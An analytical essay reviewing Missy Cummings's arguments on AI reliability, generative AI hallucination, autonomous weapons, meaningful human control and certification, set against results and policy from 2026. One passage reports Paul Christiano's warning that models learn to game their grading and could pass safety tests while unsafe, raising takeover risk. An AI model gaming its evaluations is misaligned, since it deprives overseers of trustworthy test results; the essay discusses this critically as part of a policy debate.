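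A demonstration cannot replace testing because the people who stage it choose the conditions. They can keep uncertainty so low that the machine needs only skills and rules. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it became a costly failure when IBM extended it to cancer diagnosis. Even after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A hundred perfect demonstrations are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in 33, and that limit applies only under the conditions of the demonstrations.

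Waymo has since driven more than 220 million driverless miles and is well beyond the demonstration stage in the cities it serves. Those miles show that a system built on neural networks can be useful within tested limits, as Cummings accepted in 2021, but they cannot show how it would perform outside those limits.

### Her evidence on generative AI

In her 2025 paper, Cummings applied the argument to generative AI. She wrote that on its own it cannot reliably state facts, do mathematics, reason about space or cope with uncertainty. She did not count preprints, which researchers post before peer review, as published research, so she relied largely on studies of GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in March 2023. Her evidence was therefore out of date when the paper appeared.

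| Task | Model | Result she cites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning a series of actions | GPT-4 | About 12% success |
| Planning a route | GPT-4 | 10.3% success, 14.7% with a visualisation method |
| Diagnosing complex eye cases | GPT-4 | 43.1% to 67.6% correct, far below trainee doctors |
| Scientific writing | GPT-4 | 28.6% hallucination rate |
| Legal analysis | GPT-4 | 58% hallucination rate |
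| Factual questions | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 33% to 79% hallucination rate |

The underlying studies measured narrower things than these labels suggest. Valmeekam and colleagues obtained the 12 percent figure in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) by asking GPT-4 for complete plans in problems such as restacking blocks. Cummings says the model could not do better without significant human intervention, but much of the help the researchers tested came from conventional planning software that checked or repaired the model's plans.

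Hallucination, meaning false output presented as fact, is even harder to reduce to a single rate. The 28.6 percent is the share of references that GPT-4 made up when Chelli and colleagues asked it to find papers for systematic reviews. Dahl and colleagues found a rate of 58 percent on questions about US court cases. OpenAI's range combines two models and two tests, with hallucination rates of 33 percent for o3 on questions about people and 79 percent for o4-mini on short questions that the test's makers chose partly because GPT-4 got them wrong. None of these tests measured how often models hallucinate in ordinary use or when controlling a machine.

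Cummings said on the podcast The Deep View in 2024 that companies would never get hallucination under control without a fundamental breakthrough. In her paper, she cites a proof by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that some hallucination is inevitable. The proof applies to models whose probabilities are well calibrated, and to facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. A model can avoid the problem by declining to answer.

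### Comparison with models in late 2026

Her claim about mathematics no longer holds. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent increases faster than any polynomial. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

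These results had never been proved before, so no network could have found the proofs by matching them to one in its training data. This counts against Cummings's claim that networks only recognise what they have seen, although the models may have combined known techniques, as mathematicians do. But in mathematics a proof checker rejects false steps and a failed attempt harms nobody, whereas a drone under attack may get only one attempt, with nothing on board to confirm that its choice is right.

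Models have also become good at calculation. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues reported in *TheoPhysEval* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The model also found errors in some of the human solutions. However, the problems were well defined, unlike the decision about the Iraqi factory, where some information was missing and some may have been deceptive. One error in 50 is also compatible with a true error rate of about 10 percent, which would be far too high for a weapon or a reactor.

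Models still hallucinate, as Cummings predicted, but some now do so far less than others. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a question correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

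These percentages are shares of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent means about 18 false answers, and a rate of 4 percent means about one. The low rate shows that a model can mostly avoid giving false answers, but not that it judges its own knowledge well, because a model that refuses too readily would also score low. Refusing can also be unsafe, as stalled self-driving cars have shown.

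Progress on physical tasks is more limited. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on controlling a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. In 2025 Cummings called spatial planning "well outside the ability" of generative AI, which is now too strong. But a robot that fails 39 times in 100 is not fit for dangerous work, and a simulation cannot show how it would cope with dirty sensors or real bystanders. Of these results, this one best supports her case for supervision.

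### Randomness and unpredictability

Cummings also distrusts neural networks because she considers them non-deterministic. In her 2025 paper she says they produce a different output from the same input every time they run. She told Physics Today that they are "nondeterministic by design", and gave the example of a chatbot that answers a repeated question differently. She confuses the network's calculation with a random choice that other software makes afterwards.

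Once training ends, a network's learned numbers stay fixed, and the same input gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences that can arise on parallel hardware. In a language model, the output is a score *z* for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

It then usually picks the next word at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how much the choice varies. As *T* approaches zero, the model picks the highest-scoring word every time. The changing answers that Cummings describes come mainly from this random choice. A vision network in a car or drone normally has no such random step, so it gives the same label to the same image.

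Removing the randomness does not make the answer right. Suppose a drone's network processes an image of a truck and assigns a probability of 60 percent to "tank" and 40 percent to "truck". If the software picks a label at random with those probabilities, it will be wrong in 60 percent of runs, whereas if it always picks the likelier label, it will be wrong every time.

A system can also be repeatable and still respond to a new input in a way nobody foresaw. Cummings's 2021 paper includes examples of such failures that don't require any randomness. In one study, four stickers on a stop sign could make a vision algorithm classify the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In another, changing a single pixel was enough to change an image's label.

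This unpredictability on new inputs is the real safety problem, and Cummings's case would be stronger without the claim about different outputs from the same input. She ranks uses of AI partly by how likely the same input is to produce the same answer. Developers could improve a weapon's score on that measure by setting the model's temperature to zero, without making the weapon safer. She mentions that estimates of uncertainty could be used instead, and they would be a better measure.

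### Hype and superintelligence

Cummings has long accused technology companies of overclaiming. In 2021 she criticised a "fake it 'til you make it" culture in which companies advertise immature products and sometimes have people pretend to be the AI. On The Deep View, she said Cruise had admitted needing 1.7 people to control each car. Such cases justify scepticism about particular products, but her doubts about the whole field have proved less accurate. In IHRIM's *Interview with Missy (Mary) Cummings* (2020), she expected incremental advances in fairly narrow areas, not a "tremendous leap in AI". The mathematical results of 2026 alone refute that forecast.

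She is equally dismissive of fears about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She told the Carnegie Council that "zero percent" of her brain worries about runaway AI, and that the real danger is "incompetent AI". She criticised the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, for assuming that AI is mature enough to start choosing and killing people by itself. She thinks that arguments about existential risk rest on the assumption that AI works as intended, and that they distract from urgent questions, such as whether carmakers may send untested pedestrian-detection software to cars already on the road.

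Cummings rejects a general ban or pause on AI, although she wants a moratorium on generative AI in weapons. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies were calling for a global slowdown. She called the "bluster" over AI "the biggest grift" she had ever seen, according to *AI Safety Debate Intensifies as Professor Calls Industry Slowdown Talk* (Chicago's Morning Answer, 2026). She said the technology does not do what the companies claim and they want a government handout.

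A company's warning may be true whatever its motive for giving it. Support for restrictions also extends beyond the industry. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) describes a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The organisers released a poll of 2,000 US adults in which 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI. The poll is evidence of public concern but does not show that the danger is real.

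Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, makes an argument that Cummings's objection does not answer. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Such a model does not work as intended, but it may still be very capable, which would make its faulty aims dangerous.

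Cummings could reply that taking over would require good judgement in unfamiliar situations, which is at the top of her SRKE ranking. The robot test gives that reply some support, and Christiano's three-year forecast is not itself evidence that models will acquire such judgement. But his argument raises a problem for her own remedy, testing whether AI is ready for use, because a model that has learned to game its grading might pass the tests without being safe.

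## Human control and certification of weapons

Cummings relies most heavily on testing in her work on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further instructions from a person. In 2006 she worried that computers would weaken operators' sense of responsibility for an attack. By 2019 she had concluded that operators often have too little real control to protect anyone, and that people should prove a weapon reliable before using it.

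### Responsibility and the interface

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they do. This is partly because of distance, since someone who redirects a cruise missile from 1,000 miles away sees symbols on a screen rather than the people at the target. An operator who accepts a computer's recommendation may also feel that the computer made the decision. Cummings criticised a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, which she thought could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning.

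Her evidence on distance includes Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. She reports that 35 percent refused when the victim was out of sight, compared with 70 percent when they could see the victim. But the 70 percent figure comes from a version in which participants had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When the victim was only in the same room, 60 percent refused. The effect is still large, but the participants were obeying a person rather than using a computer.

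Cummings also cites interviews in which 29 computer science students tended to hold computers partly responsible for errors. Neither study tested a weapon's interface, so the moral buffer is still only a plausible hypothesis. She has better evidence that accountability helps. In a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who had to justify their performance showed less automation bias and did better overall.

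Operators can fairly be held responsible only for what the interface lets them know. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* believed that an Iranian airliner was descending towards their ship when it was climbing. The display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change themselves during combat. Cummings therefore argues that designers share the responsibility.

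### Meaningful human control

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons want every attack to remain under "meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for UN talks in 2016, started from two premises. It is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, does not have control. They set four requirements:

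- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Identifiable people answer for the result.

A commander must also make a legal judgement about each attack. A general order from headquarters is not enough, and a weapon may not move on to another attack until a person orders it to. One attack can involve several targets, however, and Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has settled how far apart the targets may be. They fear that without a firm rule, armies will define "attack" so broadly that the commander who approves one can no longer predict what the weapon will do.

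The phrase "meaningful human control" has also shifted in meaning. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, an early proponent of the term later described it as "processes and rules, rather than physical control". On that reading, testing a weapon before use could be part of human control.

### The case for certification

Cummings called meaningful human control "illusory" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for the magazine Technology and Society. She proposed meaningful human certification instead. Where people cannot supervise each of a weapon's actions, they would prove it reliable by testing it before use.

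Cummings's argument starts from speed. Even someone paying full attention takes about half a second to see a problem and react, and in that time a missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 125 metres. For this reason, armies already let some defences against incoming rockets fire automatically. In her 2026 Geneva paper, she wrote that weapons move too fast for meaningful oversight. That claim is too broad, because oversight depends on the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which someone can stop the attack. Her papers differ on whether a Patriot crew had 10 or 15 seconds. A Tomahawk can fly for more than an hour, and her early research was about redirecting it in flight.

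Her next premise is that a nominal supervisor gives little protection. In April 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a colleague on the same plane who was talking to the fighters never learned this. One investigation found 130 human errors. The case shows that human control can fail badly, but accident reports leave out attacks that someone called off in time. Without a count of those, nobody can say how much protection a supervisor gives.

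Cummings concludes that people should exercise control at two points before the attack. A senior decision-maker should certify that the target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces should certify that the weapon can identify the target and respond to events better than a person could in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk already meets this second standard against well-mapped buildings and bridges. In 2019 no weapon that used machine learning to find moving targets came close to meeting it, so she wanted people to keep choosing those targets. She believes armed forces would have a duty to use such a weapon if one ever met the standard.

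The case for certification holds only if tests can show that the weapon is reliable, and Cummings admitted that engineers did not yet know how to test such systems. Without that premise, it would be just as logical to conclude, as campaigners do, that nobody should use a weapon that people cannot supervise.

She also makes her opponents' position sound more demanding than it is. Roff and Moyes would let another system intervene where people are too slow, and they do not require a person to watch every weapon until impact. The real disagreement is over weapons that choose their own targets. The future missile Cummings imagines, which detects a child in the last seconds of an attack and diverts itself, could meet the campaigners' standard because a person would still have chosen the target.

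### Objections to certification

Tests cannot cover every battlefield. To show at 95 percent confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 times, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials, so covering ten combinations of terrain, weather and target to the same standard would take 30,000. An enemy who learned what the tests had covered would try something else. Cummings can reply that armed forces should use a weapon only in conditions like those in its tests. This works for a missile aimed at a mapped bridge, but a weapon that searches for targets may not detect that conditions have changed.

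Certification may also leave no one answerable for a particular attack. Suppose a certified weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills the passengers. The testers certified only that it makes such mistakes less often than people do, which may still be true. The commander approved only an area and a type of target. Everyone may have followed the rules without anyone judging whether to attack that bus.

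The Technology and Society article offers a partial answer. Cummings wants to end the indemnity that protects US weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. That would give manufacturers a reason to test thoroughly and might give victims someone to sue, but paying damages is different from answering for a decision to kill. The certificate could even become a moral buffer of the kind she described in 2006, because people could excuse a decision by saying the weapon was certified, just as they could by saying the computer recommended it.

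*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), a philosophy article, suggests treating responsibility as collective. It would still prohibit weapons that operate without human supervision but accept some supervised ones under strict conditions. One drawback of sharing responsibility, which Cummings pointed out in 2006, is that people in groups tend to feel less responsible for a task than people working alone.

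Certifying a target is at least as hard as certifying a weapon. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away, and reviewers missed the error. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, so no test of the weapon would have prevented the deaths. Cummings says accountability for such a mistake is at least clear, because people chose the target.

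### The proposed moratorium on generative AI

In her 2025 paper, Cummings called for a ban on using generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern" any weapon, whether on board or remotely. The ban would last until researchers can model and predict hallucinations and developers have access to real-world test sites. She thinks hallucinations cannot be eliminated, but she wants to know when they are likely so that engineers can reduce the risk. For example, if shadows in tunnels make a car detect objects that are not there, brighter headlights might help. She does not say how accurate the predictions must be, so it is unclear what would end the ban.

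Cummings does not think human supervision would make generative AI acceptable in the meantime, because a stream of false information would overload operators and make automation bias more likely.

Cummings plots the risk on a chart. The vertical axis is safety-criticality, the likelihood that a failure will kill or severely injure someone. The horizontal axis is non-determinism, the likelihood that the same input will produce different answers. Robot vacuum cleaners are at the bottom, because even one that moves at random can do little harm. Self-driving cars are near the top right, and weapons that use generative AI are in the corner above them, where both risks are greatest.

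The vertical axis is useful because the same error matters more in a weapon than in a vacuum cleaner. The horizontal axis is less useful, because a repeatable system can still be dangerous. Cummings describes the Patriot as mainly automated, following fixed rules, which would put it towards the upper left of the chart, where she rates the risk as only moderate, yet Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. The positions on the chart are also her own judgements, not measurements.

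Her main example of a decision too uncertain for AI is whether to attack the Iraqi factory with a "baby milk" sign, which was bombed in 1991. Hitting the factory was easier because it was a fixed building, the kind of target for which she considers the Tomahawk better than a pilot.

Generative AI could cause harm without guiding a weapon. If a model summarising intelligence produced a false record of weapons production, that record could lead officials to approve the strike, and an accurate missile would then destroy the wrong building. A moratorium covering only guidance would not prevent this, but Cummings also wants to keep generative AI out of targeting.

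The factory is an awkward example for certification, however, because testers can score a weapon on whether it hits a building, but not on the disputed decision to attack it. Cummings adds that the decision-maker was under time pressure, although in 2019 she wrote that planners usually have days or weeks to consider fixed targets. With that much time, a person can exercise real control over the choice.

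At the end of the paper she answers two objections to the moratorium. The first is that restrictions slow innovation and deprive society of jobs and useful technology. The second, which she largely accepts, is that developers discover many failures only when they use a system in the real world. In response, she proposes a national research programme on hallucinations, along with physical test ranges where weapons can be tried in realistic conditions without endangering the public. Test ranges are a sensible compromise, but they might miss some failures, since by her own account the worst problems with self-driving cars appeared on public roads.

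Cummings does not address the objection that an enemy might ignore the moratorium. In 2019 she had made the same argument against a ban on autonomous weapons, saying that formal bans do not stop rogue actors.

### Prohibition or testing

In a February 2026 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings called a ban on AI in weapons impractical. She asked governments to invest in physical test ranges, and asked the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to develop specific testing protocols together. Sharing the costs and results would let each country learn from failures it had not seen itself.

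The two positions are compatible, because a country could prohibit generative AI in weapons for now while testing other kinds of AI. The Geneva paper still describes generative AI as "highly unsuitable" for weapons, but it does not repeat the call for a moratorium, and its main argument against a ban would also count against a moratorium. Cummings argues that a ban is impractical because the AI in a weapon may be the same as the AI in a smart home device or an aircraft's route planner. Generative AI has at least as many civilian uses.

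That reason is weak in any case, because governments can prohibit a use without prohibiting the technology. Chlorine, for example, is banned as a weapon but legal for treating water. Checking compliance would be harder with software, which leaves no physical trace and can change overnight. Cummings also points to the countries that have stayed out of the Ottawa Convention, the treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The absence of the United States, Russia and China supports her doubts about universal bans, although most countries have joined.

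In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a separate category for weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, with rules based on how the models behave. They want the rules to address unexpected escalation as well as unreliability. Cummings's test would not detect the risk of escalation, because a weapon could identify every target correctly and still turn a minor clash into a war.

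Cummings criticises a 2024 Foreign Affairs article in which Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter wanted AI to work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". She describes them as pundits with no technical background in AI, but Elbaum is a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia. Their remark that human control is often "more nominal than real" is close to her 2019 argument. If an operator cannot understand or stop an attack, keeping that person in place adds delay but little safety. She differs from them mainly because she thinks the technology is not ready to operate without human control.

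### US policy

Cummings writes that the US Defense Department insists on a human in the loop when a weapon contains AI, meaning that a person must take part in each decision to fire. She treats this as an admission that the military does not trust AI. But the department's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, has no such requirement. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates it.

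The directive permits such weapons, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need, and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles are exempt from it. Drone crews may well approve every strike, as Cummings says, but the Pentagon could change that practice without changing the directive.

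US policy is closer to requiring certification than to requiring a human in the loop. The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, a legal review and further tests after significant changes. But it requires only "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, whereas Cummings wants proof that it performs better than a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive's wording on human judgement was as ambiguous as before. Tan (2026) noted in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definition of "autonomous weapon" is still disputed.

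In June 2026 a Senate committee approved draft rules that would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention and keep records of how they selected targets. The military would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. If those reports included attacks that operators stopped, they would help show how much protection a human supervisor gives, which accident reports cannot show.

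Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

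The department is also preparing to use autonomy more. In December 2026 an internal memo set deadlines for work on a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Yet the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate's draft would make that office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work under realistic conditions.
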